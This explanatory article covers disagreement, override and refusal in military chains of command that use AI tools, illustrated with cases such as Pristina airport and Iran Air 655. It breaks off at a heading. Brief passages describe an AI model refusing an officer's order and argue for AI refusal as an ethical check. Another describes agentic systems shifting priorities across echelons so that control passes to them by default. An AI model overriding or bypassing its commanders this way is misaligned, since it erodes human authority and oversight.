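# Non-concurrence and override in layered military decision systems that use AI

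## Who recommends, who decides, and what it means not to concur

Non-concurrence is a stated disagreement with a recommendation or a proposed decision. In an armed force, it does not by itself stop anything, because the person with authority hears the objection and then decides. An override is a decision by someone with authority that replaces another's recommendation, objection or action. Both are old practices of military staffs, and for most of that history everyone involved was human. Armed forces now also use AI systems to recommend, rank or start actions at more than one level of command. Either side of a disagreement may therefore be an AI system or an officer relying on one.

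### Commanders, staffs and orders

In a chain of command, each commander takes orders from the one above and gives orders to those below. Each level is called an echelon. In an army, a division commands several brigades, a brigade several battalions, and a battalion several companies. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024), a doctrine manual for officers, gives a rule of thumb that one person can command three to seven subordinate organisations well. Beyond that, the force needs another layer, and each extra layer slows information going up or down. A disagreement therefore takes longer to go up the chain when it has to pass through more levels.

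Command belongs to a person, not a committee, and the commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do, including things the commander never knew about. Under the U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine on mission command (an approach in which the commander sets the purpose and leaves much of the method to subordinates), commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

The commander has a staff of officers for intelligence, operations, supply and other areas, who gather information, compare options, make recommendations and write up orders. Their authority comes from the commander. The Australian Defence Force expects them to give honest, independent opinions, and then to carry out the commander's decision even when it goes against their advice.

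This section distinguishes recommendations, orders and authorisations to use force. A recommendation is advice that binds nobody until someone with authority adopts it. An order is a direction from someone with command authority, which the recipient must obey unless it is unlawful. An authorisation to use force is permission to fire, on a particular target or within stated limits, and whoever holds it may decide not to use it. Two examples from Joey Gagnard's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, in The Cipher Brief, show why authorisations need separate treatment. A commander can tell an autonomous system to find the enemy within a defined area, or to find and destroy targets there. The system and the area may be identical in both cases, but only the second instruction carries permission to kill.

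### Where AI comes in

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends options to a person who decides. An AI agent plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools, without a person approving each step. Some products fit both definitions.

Three captains, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, give an unusually detailed account of this in a working headquarters in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. They served on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The staff produced three complete brigade operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. That pace met the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, under which a headquarters leaves two-thirds of the planning time to the units below it.

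When the division's order arrived, an AI tool extracted the order's tasks, constraints and deadlines, and within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a warning order (early notice of what is coming). Later, the lead plans officer stood at a map and talked through the operation for twenty minutes while another tool transcribed the talk. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The brigade's executive officer also had an AI tool generate awkward questions about the plan and took them into a staff meeting.

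The staff kept AI out of the commander's own work of setting intent (the short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state), choosing the decisive operation, authorising fires, accepting risk and signing orders. Officers built the courses of action by hand. They caught errors in the AI output: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, control measures that were not in the original order, and movement times off by thirty to sixty minutes.

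This is a unit's report on itself, from a connected and unclassified exercise, and it includes no comparison with a staff working without AI. It is still decent evidence about which jobs went to the machine. One of those jobs, extracting the *implied* tasks from the division's order, matters more for disagreement than the speed does. Implied tasks are things the order requires without stating them. If the AI tool had missed one and no officer had noticed, the brigade and the division would have understood the mission differently without anyone having objected.

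Elsewhere, AI does the work that this brigade reserved for people. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action in under a minute and scored 97 percent for viability. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. The trial lasted only two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, so there is little reason to expect the same gap with raw wartime data. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders structured options within seconds. Officials say people will keep authority over targeting decisions.

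Agents can also direct other agents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines a design for the Brazilian armed forces in which a coordinating agent splits a request into subtasks and assigns them to specialised agents. Anything that could affect operational or weapon systems must pass a human-approval gate. Below that gate, agents from different services or command levels may exchange information. The design exists only on paper, but it shows that disagreement between agents would first appear before a matter reaches the person who approves it.

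That gate puts a human in the loop, so a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. If the person is busy, asleep or cut off, nothing happens in the first arrangement, while in the second the action goes ahead. Forces move tasks from the first arrangement towards the second as they gain confidence. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command as saying that all of his agents' work currently has a human in the loop, and that his headquarters is deciding, daily and weekly, what to let them do alone.

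### Four kinds of disagreement

In a headquarters with this equipment, a disagreement can take any of four forms.

1. A person rejects an AI's recommendation. The brigade's section chiefs did this whenever they struck an invented control measure out of a draft.
2. An AI declines a person's order. An officer tells a model to draft a strike plan and gets a refusal back, because of the model's training or because of a rule that someone built into the system.
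3. AI systems at two echelons disagree. The division's system puts a target at the top of its list and the brigade's system leaves it off.
4. Two human commanders disagree, each relying on an AI. This looks like the most ordinary dispute in any army, except that each commander's case now rests partly on an output that the other may have no means of inspecting.

Refusal goes further than non-concurrence because it means not carrying out an order or request, with or without a reason. Air University's *Mission Command* gives an argument for considering refusal by AI: human subordinates can refuse an unethical order, and a force that hands their decisions to AI may lose that check.

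Two AI systems can disagree without either being faulty. Neighbouring units may run different software. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described how his team built an agent in a tent at Fort Campbell alongside soldiers of the 101st. Tools built this way fit the unit they came from, and the headquarters above may use different ones. The systems may also have different data. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports a Navy Department plan to run language models and agents aboard warships and with Marine units even when an enemy has jammed their communications. A system that is cut off keeps working from the last data it received, while the system at the higher headquarters continues to receive updates.

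When someone objects, a person with authority can override the objection, or someone can refer the disagreement to a higher authority for decision. A party with a veto can block the action, and the other party cannot overrule the veto. If nobody settles the dispute in time, the system follows its default, which may be to act, hold or abort. Whoever set that default has then decided the dispute in advance, perhaps without foreseeing it.

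### When advice reads like an order

There is little dispute that, formally, a recommendation from a higher headquarters' AI is advice. The division's software holds no rank, so the brigade commander may follow its output or ignore it, and a division commander who wants the recommended action taken can order it. Gagnard's column argues more generally that a commander can delegate control to a machine while keeping command. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* takes a similar position but is much more enthusiastic about the machines. It proposes that the Pentagon treat AI agents as subordinates while human commanders hold all the authority and bear all the risk.

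This view seems right about who is entitled to decide, but it is hard to recognise which kind of message has just arrived when reading it on a screen and under pressure.

Human staffs blurred that line long before AI. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 101 5 Staff Officers Field Manual The Staff and Combat Orders* (1940), orders passed from commander to commander, but a commander could let staff officers work out the details directly with other units' staffs. The Australian Defence Force today separates command channels from staff channels, yet its staff channels carry "controlling instructions" as well as reports and planning information, and a commander may authorise staff officers to decide in the commander's name. A brigade officer who gets a message from the division's operations section does not usually ask whether the general personally meant it. That habit is sensible when people write the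 messages, but the officer will probably apply it to an AI's output too if the output arrives on the same channel in the same format.

Orders and machine advice may also arrive together. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander issues orders while algorithms generate options for where to engage the enemy. Platoon leaders refine the options and issue their own guidance. Jensen and Kwon present this as mission command working well. They may be right, but platoon leaders would still need to know which parts of what they receive are binding.

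Career incentives push officers towards obedience. *Who Really Commands?*, a Defense.info commentary on Murielle Delaporte's writing about AI and command, warns that mission command will wither if training consistently rewards officers for following the machine's recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also encourages obedience, although *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that little behavioural research on it exists in military settings. The rules may give the officer little help. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australian targeting doctrine does not settle what standard a soldier must meet when the recommendation comes from AI, the tool belongs to a coalition partner, and the soldier has seconds to authorise.

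Sometimes a system changes priorities without sending a message that anyone could misread. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that does this across echelons as a battle develops. This is a form of control, so the right to decide passes to the system by default, without any commander handing it over. A new priority at one echelon then sets off new tasks at the echelon below. From outside, a change based on new intelligence looks the same as one based on a misinterpretation of the commander's intent, so a brigade that wanted to object would not know which it was objecting to.

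*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists four properties that would keep such output advisory in practice as well as in name. Authorised people can reject the output without breaking the workflow, and they can see which model, data and rules shaped it. Ambiguous or high-consequence cases go automatically to higher review, and the output cannot trigger force by itself. The Pentagon's assurances about Agent Network mostly concern the last property, but the first may well be harder to achieve. If rejecting a recommendation means rebuilding a target list by hand, few officers will reject it, even if it is formally only advisory.

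A brigade staff that knows the division's orders begin as AI drafts might make the opposite mistake and treat a signed order as one more suggestion.

The confusion causes delay and conflicting action. Delay occurs when a subordinate stops to ask whether the message is an order, and the opportunity passes or the enemy acts first while the question goes up the chain of command. Conflicting action occurs when one unit treats the message as binding, another treats it as optional, and each acts on the assumption that the other has read it the same way. The U.S. Army already tells subordinates who are thinking of acting on their own initiative to weigh the benefit against the risk of desynchronising the whole operation, but they can do this only if they know what everyone else believes the plan to be. One obvious remedy, requiring a human commander to confirm every machine recommendation, reduces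 conflict but adds delay. The other, letting each echelon act on its own reading, does the reverse.

### A division, a brigade and a strike

Suppose a division's AI recommends a strike on a vehicle in one brigade's area, having classified it as a mobile rocket launcher from satellite images and intercepted radio signals. The brigade's AI uses cameras on small drones flying close by. It classifies the vehicle as a civilian truck and does not concur. The vehicle will soon move, and the brigade's guns are the ones within range.

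Nobody has given an order yet. The division's AI has made a recommendation, which the brigade staff can see, and the brigade's AI has made a contrary one to the brigade commander. Neither system has a veto, and neither has a plainly better sensor picture, since the division has more kinds of sources and the brigade has a closer look. The U.S. Army expects commanders at each echelon to understand the situation slightly differently, and the two systems' inputs differ in the same way.

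If the brigade commander reads the division's message as an order, the guns fire at a vehicle the brigade's own system has classified as a truck, and civilians may die. If the commander reads it as advice and asks the division to confirm, the vehicle may leave before the answer comes, and if it was a launcher, it could then fire on somebody. If the commander reads it as advice, decides against it and says nothing, the division could send an aircraft instead, into airspace the brigade believes is clear. The outcome depends largely on what the two headquarters take silence to mean. Under command by negation, a subordinate announces an intended action and carries it out unless the superior forbids it, so the brigade could announce that it was holding fire and then hold. The division commander can end the dispute with a lawful order, but only if someone tells the commander about it before the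 vehicle leaves.

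## How armed forces handle disagreement between people

Officers sometimes think a higher headquarters is wrong, as the brigade commander in that example does. Armed forces have at least five established ways of handling such a disagreement. Which one applies depends mostly on whether anyone has given an order yet, whether both sides serve the same country, and whether the order is legal.

| Procedure | Who objects, and to whom | By when | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
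|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written non-concurrence | A staff section, to the author of a proposal | The author's deadline for replies | The commander | The proposal waits |
| Mission command | A subordinate whose order no longer fits, to the superior | As soon as the subordinate can report | The subordinate at first, then the superior | The subordinate acts within the superior's intent |
| Command by negation | A superior, to a subordinate who is about to act | Before the action | The superior | The subordinate goes ahead |
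| National red card | A country's representative, to the coalition commander | Before that country's forces act | That country, for its own forces | Its forces stay out, though others may go |
| Refusal of an unlawful order | Whoever receives the order, to whoever gave it | Before carrying it out | The recipient at first, perhaps a court later | The recipient does not act, though someone else may |

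### Objecting on paper

An American staff officer who wants a commander to decide something often writes either a staff study, which analyses a problem and ends in a recommendation, or a shorter decision paper. Two U.S. Army manuals, the older *ATTP 5-0.1* and *FM 6-0* (2015), give guidance on such papers.

The author sends a draft to every section that the proposal affects and sets a date for replies. Each section concurs or non-concurs, and a section that non-concurs writes down why. The author first tries to remove the objection, usually by changing the draft. If that fails, the author writes an answer, which Army staffs call a consideration of non-concurrence. The paper then goes to the commander with the objection and the answer attached, and the commander can side with either.

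The attachment is the useful part. The author cannot quietly drop an objection, and the commander reads it in the objector's own words.

The Defense Department uses a stricter version when it writes its own policies. Under DoD Instruction 5025.01, a component that non-concurs with a draft must support its position with a comment that qualifies as critical. The only valid grounds are a conflict with law or existing policy, an unnecessary risk to life or equipment, waste, or an unreasonable burden on the component. Disputes that the staffs cannot settle go to more senior officials.

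Nothing happens while a paper circulates, so an office without a veto can get much of the effect of one by answering late. A base that wants a system to counter small drones may need clearance to use radio frequencies, permission to connect the system to military networks, a weapons safety review and a legal review. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires the offices responsible to treat delay as an operational risk.

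The memorandum makes it harder to reject a request. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, any rejection must include a signed explanation and go to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Every approval hurdle gets a named owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If an office has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office, according to a department release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer republished. The delay does not count as approval, so the requester still has to wait.

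Two other provisions limit objections. An office must use approvals and test results that another service already has for the same equipment, and a service may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, the office issues an interim or conditional approval, which gives an official who still has doubts an alternative to full approval or refusal.

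Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrections remove references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support. Completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The changes Vincent describes do not affect the written reasons or the 30-day rule.

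The arrangement requires officials to explain refusals in writing but not approvals, an imbalance that is probably deliberate. The explanations go to a body whose job is to get counter-drone equipment into use, and whose spokesman told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Officials with sound objections may decide that refusing is not worth the paperwork and attention. The memorandum also does not change the rules on operational use, so nobody can cite it as permission to shoot. It is relevant here because it gives a disagreement a time limit, a named owner and a written reason, which ordinary staff coordination often lacks. However, the 30-day limit is too long to help a brigade watching a vehicle that will soon move.

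### When an order no longer fits

Once a commander has signed an order, a subordinate can no longer non-concur and must obey. Mission command still allows the subordinate to depart from the order in some circumstances. Under *ADP 6-0*, the Army's 2019 manual on the subject, a subordinate follows the order until it no longer suits the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unexpected or a much better opportunity has appeared. The subordinate then adjusts, stays within the commander's intent, and reports as soon as possible. This is allowed because no plan covers everything, and the person on the spot often understands events better than the person who wrote it.

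The U.S. Air Force has a nearly identical rule. Under *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command*, this kind of initiative applies when orders no longer fit or when unforeseen threats or opportunities arise, and it depends on commanders and subordinates understanding the mission in the same way.

One of the Army manual's examples is the American airborne landing in Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered the paratroopers far from their drop zones, and many could not find their units or commanders, so they could not carry out their orders as written. Small groups, led by whichever officer or sergeant was present, attacked the enemy forces they came across. This served the purpose of the landing by keeping those forces away from the beaches.

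That case is easy because the facts had changed and nobody could ask for new orders. Mission command helps much less when a subordinate has the same facts as the superior and simply disagrees. The manual lets the subordinate change only the method, not the purpose, while some American officers hold that a good unit must sometimes act contrary to its orders. Mission command was never meant to exempt subordinates from authority. The 2019 revision also restored "command and control" as the broader idea, and the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* explains that mission command is now the Army's approach to exercising authority.

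Suppose the division commander orders the brigade to fire on the suspected rocket launcher. If the brigade's drones have since filmed a farmer loading the vehicle with vegetables, the brigade has information that the order did not take into account, so it can hold fire and report. If the division commander has already seen that footage and still wants the strike, the brigade has no new information, and mission command gives it no authority to hold fire.

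### Going ahead unless someone says stop

Command by negation, which some navies call command by veto, reverses the burden of objecting, so that the *superior* has to speak up.

*Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, traces command by veto to the Second World War and the decade after it. A captain could once follow a fight from the bridge, where observation and signals came together, and sleep in a cabin a few metres away. Radar and sonar then supplied more information than anyone could combine on a bridge, so the U.S. Navy set up a separate room, the Combat Information Centre, to combine it. Aircraft and guided weapons left less time to decide, and no captain could stay alert and informed 24 hours a day, so captains began to let trained warfare officers make decisions for them, usually about weapons. The captain listens, in the room or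 on a communications circuit, and intervenes only to change or stop a decision.

*JP 3-32*, the American joint manual on maritime operations, extends this to groups of ships. The officer in tactical command may put one subordinate in charge of air and missile defence, another in charge of countering submarines, and a third in charge of countering enemy ships. Each acts as needed without delay and keeps the officer in tactical command informed. Several of these commanders may want to use different weapons on the same ship, so only one of them is allowed to direct where it goes.

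Officers use the same logic in messages that announce what a ship will do "unless otherwise directed". If the superior agrees, nobody has to send anything further, which helps when the radio is busy or transmitting would give away a position.

The weakness of treating silence as consent is that the superior may be asleep, may be reading something else, or may never have received the message. The Australian article addresses this by defining command by veto as a delegation that a subordinate exercises *in the presence of* the officer who made it. A captain standing in the operations room hears the announcement, but a headquarters 500 kilometres away may not receive it, so applying the shipboard practice to messages sent there carries more risk.

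Navies also limit what subordinates may do under command by veto. The article describes it as suited to defensive or procedural actions, carried out as pre-planned responses within defined limits. A crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but it usually has longer when it is attacking someone else. The captain decides how much freedom each delegate has, and may change it as the threat changes or when leaving the operations room. A warfare officer might answer a challenge from a foreign warship with an authorised reply and tell the captain immediately afterwards. The captain remains accountable throughout. Machines can already act under the same arrangement. The crew of an Australian destroyer can set its Aegis combat system to fire on threats that meet certain parameters unless a person intervenes.

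Cruise missile strikes on land fall outside it. A higher headquarters develops and approves a Tomahawk mission. Only the ship's captain, not a warfare officer, can authorise the launch, and the captain can veto it only for the safety of the ship and its immediate surroundings. The captain cannot see the target from the ship, so has little basis for any other objection. In the strike example, the brigade has drone footage of the target, which would be wasted if the brigade could object only for the safety of its own guns.

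### Red cards in coalitions

In the cases so far, both sides shared a commander who could settle the matter, but coalition partners may not have one. Governments normally negotiate how much authority a multinational commander has over their forces, and *JP 3-32* notes that this authority can differ from country to country. One government may grant operational control, which lets the commander organise and employ its forces, while another grants only coordinating authority, which lets the commander require consultation but not compel agreement.

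In a coalition air operations centre, each contributing country typically has a senior officer, called the red-card holder, who checks planned missions against that country's law, policy and rules of engagement. If a mission would breach them, the officer plays the red card and that country's aircraft do not fly it. The coalition commander may argue or ask the officer to consult national authorities, but cannot overrule the decision.

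The red card is a veto in the strict sense, but it blocks only one country's part in an attack. If one ally refuses a target, the commander can give it to another, so the red card stops the strike altogether only when nobody else can reach the target. In the Kosovo air campaign of 1999, governments went further and argued over whether NATO should hit certain targets at all. President Jacques Chirac of France later took credit for the Belgrade bridges that NATO had left standing.

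A red-card holder can refuse their country's part in a coalition plan without showing that the plan is wrong. Most of America's allies have joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States has not, so an American commander could lawfully order the use of mines that a British officer could not lawfully help to lay. Arguing about the merits will not resolve such a disagreement, but the red card lets both officers follow their own country's law.

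### Pristina airport, June 1999

The best-known refusal inside a coalition came days after the Kosovo campaign ended. On 12 June 1999, a NATO-led peacekeeping force entered Kosovo under a British officer, Lieutenant General Sir Mike Jackson. His NATO superior was an American, General Wesley Clark, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. About 200 Russian soldiers had driven from Bosnia through Serbia and reached Pristina airport first.

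Clark feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements and set up its own sector, which might have partitioned Kosovo. He had already wanted NATO troops to reach the airfield before the Russians, but that did not happen. On 13 June, at Jackson's headquarters, he told Jackson to block the runway.

Jackson refused. He thought the small Russian force was isolated and that confronting it was dangerous and unnecessary, and he questioned whether Clark had the authority to order it. In his memoir, *Soldier*, he recalls telling Clark, "I'm not going to start World War Three for you." Clark writes in his own memoir, *Waging Modern War*, that he believed he had the backing of NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, and that he told Jackson the order was legal and an officer who could not accept it would have to resign.

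Jackson called General Sir Charles Guthrie, the head of the British armed forces, who agreed with him and told Clark so. Clark then called General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and learned that Washington did not want a confrontation either. Without British troops or firm American support, Clark could not get his order to block the runway carried out.

James Blunt, later a pop singer, was a young officer further down the chain of command, with the leading British column. He told the BBC in 2010 that he too had been ready to risk a court martial rather than obey an order to attack the Russians.

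The reinforcements never came, because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria would not let Russian transport aircraft cross their airspace. The Russians at the airfield ran short of supplies, and British troops gave them food and water. On 18 June the United States and Russia agreed that Russian soldiers would serve in Kosovo without a sector of their own.

Jackson, a NATO subordinate, disagreed with a NATO order and took the dispute to his own capital, whose support gave his refusal the effect of a red card. He did not claim that blocking a runway was a war crime, so this was not a refusal on legal grounds in the usual sense. The case is good evidence that rank alone does not settle disputes between allies, even when the superior has given the order in the plainest terms.

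The incident is weaker evidence that Jackson judged the danger correctly. Three other governments had closed their airspace, which removed the threat that worried Clark. If Russian aircraft had landed that afternoon, historians might view the order more favorably. The closed airspace also allowed time for the telephone calls, because the generals could safely leave the runway open while they argued. The same procedure would work much less well in a dispute where waiting is itself dangerous.

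### Refusing an unlawful order

Jackson had the support of a government. A soldier who receives an order from an officer of the same army usually has no comparable authority to call, and relies mainly on the law for protection.

Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for US military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at their own risk. This inference does not apply to an obviously illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying a lawful order. If the case goes to trial, a military judge decides whether the order was lawful.

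Obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it. Lieutenant William Calley argued that he was following his captain's orders when he was tried for the 1968 killing of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A court martial convicted him of murdering 22 of them. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973 because anyone of ordinary understanding would have recognised that an order to kill unresisting civilians was illegal.

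Specialist Michael New took the opposite risk in 1995, when he refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia, arguing that the order was unlawful. The judge ruled that the order was lawful, and New left the Army with a bad-conduct discharge.

Some orders fall between those cases because they are unlawful but not obviously so. A soldier who obeys such an order probably has a defence, but one who refuses must rely on a judge agreeing, months later and with more information, that it was unlawful. Soldiers who want to stay out of trouble therefore have reason to obey whenever there is doubt. The law largely intends this, because an army could not function if every soldier contested every order.

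International law has a similar structure. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a superior's order excuses a crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the excuse can only arise for war crimes. The United States has not joined the treaty. Under Rule 154 of the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law (rules that bind states through their general practice), every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under Rule 155, obedience does not excuse a subordinate who knew the act was unlawful, or who should have known because it was manifestly unlawful.

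In practice, a soldier who suspects that an order is criminal would first ask the superior to repeat or clarify it, since some orders that seem criminal are only badly worded, and would consult a military lawyer if one is available. If the order stands, the soldier must immediately decide whether to obey. Refusing keeps that soldier from committing the crime, but it does not cancel the order, and the superior can give it to someone else.

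These rules work best when everyone agrees on the facts and the facts are appalling, and they give much less guidance when people disagree about the facts. An order to destroy an enemy rocket launcher is lawful, and it does not become manifestly unlawful because a second sensor suggests that the target is a truck. If the brigade commander *knows* that the vehicle is a civilian truck, firing on it is a crime no matter who gave the order. A commander who only thinks this more likely than not has a serious reason to object but a much weaker legal basis for refusing. Whether a machine should also refuse unlawful orders is a separate question, since none of these penalties can apply to it.

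### Nuclear launch

American nuclear launch procedures leave the least room for disagreement. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the order does not require the consent of the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs or Congress.

If there is time, the president confers with senior commanders and advisers, who can object. The president then chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon's command centre sends a short coded message to the launch crews, who compare it with codes from a locked safe. If the codes match, the crews launch.

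Each check tests only whether the order is genuine, so requiring two officers to act together guards against a rogue officer but not against a bad decision by the president. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of the system, pointed out that commands from two of a missile squadron's five control centres are enough to launch the missiles, even if the crews in the other three all refuse.

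In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to fire had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

The law on unlawful orders still applies, so an officer may have a legal duty to refuse an order, but there is no procedure for deciding within minutes whether the officer is right. General Robert Kehler, who had commanded American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military does not have to follow an illegal order, and that in such a case he would have said he was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, told the same hearing that a president could replace a reluctant commander.

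This design has a serious argument in its favour. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and after detection and warning the president might have only a few minutes to decide. If an officer could block a lawful order, an unelected person would hold a veto over the gravest decision a government can make, and an enemy might doubt that retaliation would come. But the system depends very heavily on one person's judgement. Some governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but those promises do not reduce this dependence, because the president is already a human in control.

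### What these procedures assume about people

These procedures depend heavily on the reasons people give for disagreeing. A commander who reads a non-concurrence can send for the officer who wrote it and ask how sure they are, what they saw and what would change their mind. Guthrie could ask Jackson the same things by telephone. These conversations often settle the disagreement because one side knows something the other does not.

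People also face personal consequences for being wrong. New lost his career for refusing an order, Calley went to prison for obeying one, and Clark and Jackson each risked his reputation in a dispute over a runway. This risk is useful to others because an officer who refuses an order despite the likely consequences must think the matter serious. The superior can take the refusal as evidence of that, and it is much stronger evidence than an objection that carries no risk for the objector.

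These procedures take very different amounts of time. Staff papers take days or weeks, and the Pristina dispute took hours. Command by negation can work in seconds, but only because officers agreed on the responses beforehand and the captain is listening.

If two human staffs disagreed about the vehicle, the brigade commander would call the division commander and describe what the drones had seen. If they spoke in time, the division commander could settle the dispute through ordinary command authority. When the two assessments come from AI systems, the commanders can still talk, but each may be able to report only what a system concluded and how confident it was. The division commander would then have to choose between two classifications that neither officer can explain.

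## When people reject a machine's recommendation, and when they fail to

An officer who cannot explain a machine's classification can still reject it, but the authority to do so is rarely enough. To reject it for a good reason, the officer needs evidence from another source, time to examine it, and an idea of when the machine tends to be wrong. It also helps if nobody will punish the officer for a delay.

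The brigade commander in the strike example has the evidence, because the brigade's own drones are filming the vehicle. Many officers would have only the system's output and whatever data its designers chose to display. Knowledge of the system's failures is harder to get. Oktenli's opinion article *Military AI* gives the example of a screen showing 87 percent confidence. That number means almost nothing unless the developers validated the system on cases like the present one, and it looks the same whether or not they did. The penalties also usually favor following the recommendation. An officer who waits and loses the launcher has to explain the rockets it later fired, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can at least point to the recommendation.

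Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. An approval step offers little protection against errors of omission, because there is no recommendation to reject.

### Iran Air Flight 655

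On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the U.S. cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft it tracked by radar, so investigators could later compare the crew's memories with the data. The sequence below comes mainly from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), with times converted to local time and distances in nautical miles.

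| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:47 | Flight 655 takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also uses. Vincennes detects it 47 miles away, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 9:49 | Vincennes begins radio warnings. The airliner does not answer. |
| 9:50 | An operator reports a military identification code and a possible F-14 fighter. |
| 9:51 | Vincennes tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. He concurs, but tells the ship to warn it first. An officer on Vincennes calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge this. |
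| 9:52 | The aircraft passes 20 miles. Rogers holds fire. |
| 9:53 | Operators start reporting that the aircraft is descending. The radar shows it climbing past 11,000 feet. Rogers decides to fire. |
| 9:54 | Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. |

The Aegis data were correct in this case, although writers on automation often use the case to show people trusting a machine too much. The system recorded a climbing aircraft that sent only a civilian code. It could not identify aircraft types, and a person supplied the F-14 label. An operator had left his code reader pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner left, and he probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data.

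The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story unconsciously bend new data to fit it. Cox (2018), in the Navy history *The Fog of War*, gives a more mundane explanation. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its old track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to an American jet descending towards a carrier. Someone then told him, correctly, that 4474 was descending. The investigators did not adopt this explanation, but their timeline gives it some support. A crew member briefly called up track 4474 at 9:52, when that jet was flying at 448 knots. Several of the crew remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, although it never went much above 385.

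The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the true altitude on the console in front of him, which could have corrected these errors. He did not check it, because he trusted the people reporting to him. Rogers was watching a large display that could not show altitude. Another crew member looked for the flight in the airline schedule but missed it, which Cox attributes to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

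Rogers learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He thought a correct altitude report would probably not have changed the outcome, because Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was heading for his ship and ignoring warnings. Crowe may be correct about Rogers in that minute, but the crew would probably not have grown so certain if someone had challenged the F-14 label at 9:50.

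Captains already knew the danger of waiting to fire. In May 1987 the crew of another American ship, USS Stark, did not fire on an approaching Iraqi jet. The jet's missiles killed 37 sailors, and the Navy removed the captain. New rules then reminded captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. After Flight 655, Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for passing on information he had not checked. Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the defence secretary agreed. Any captain who compared the two cases could see that failing to fire had brought the heavier punishment.

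### The doubts on USS Sides

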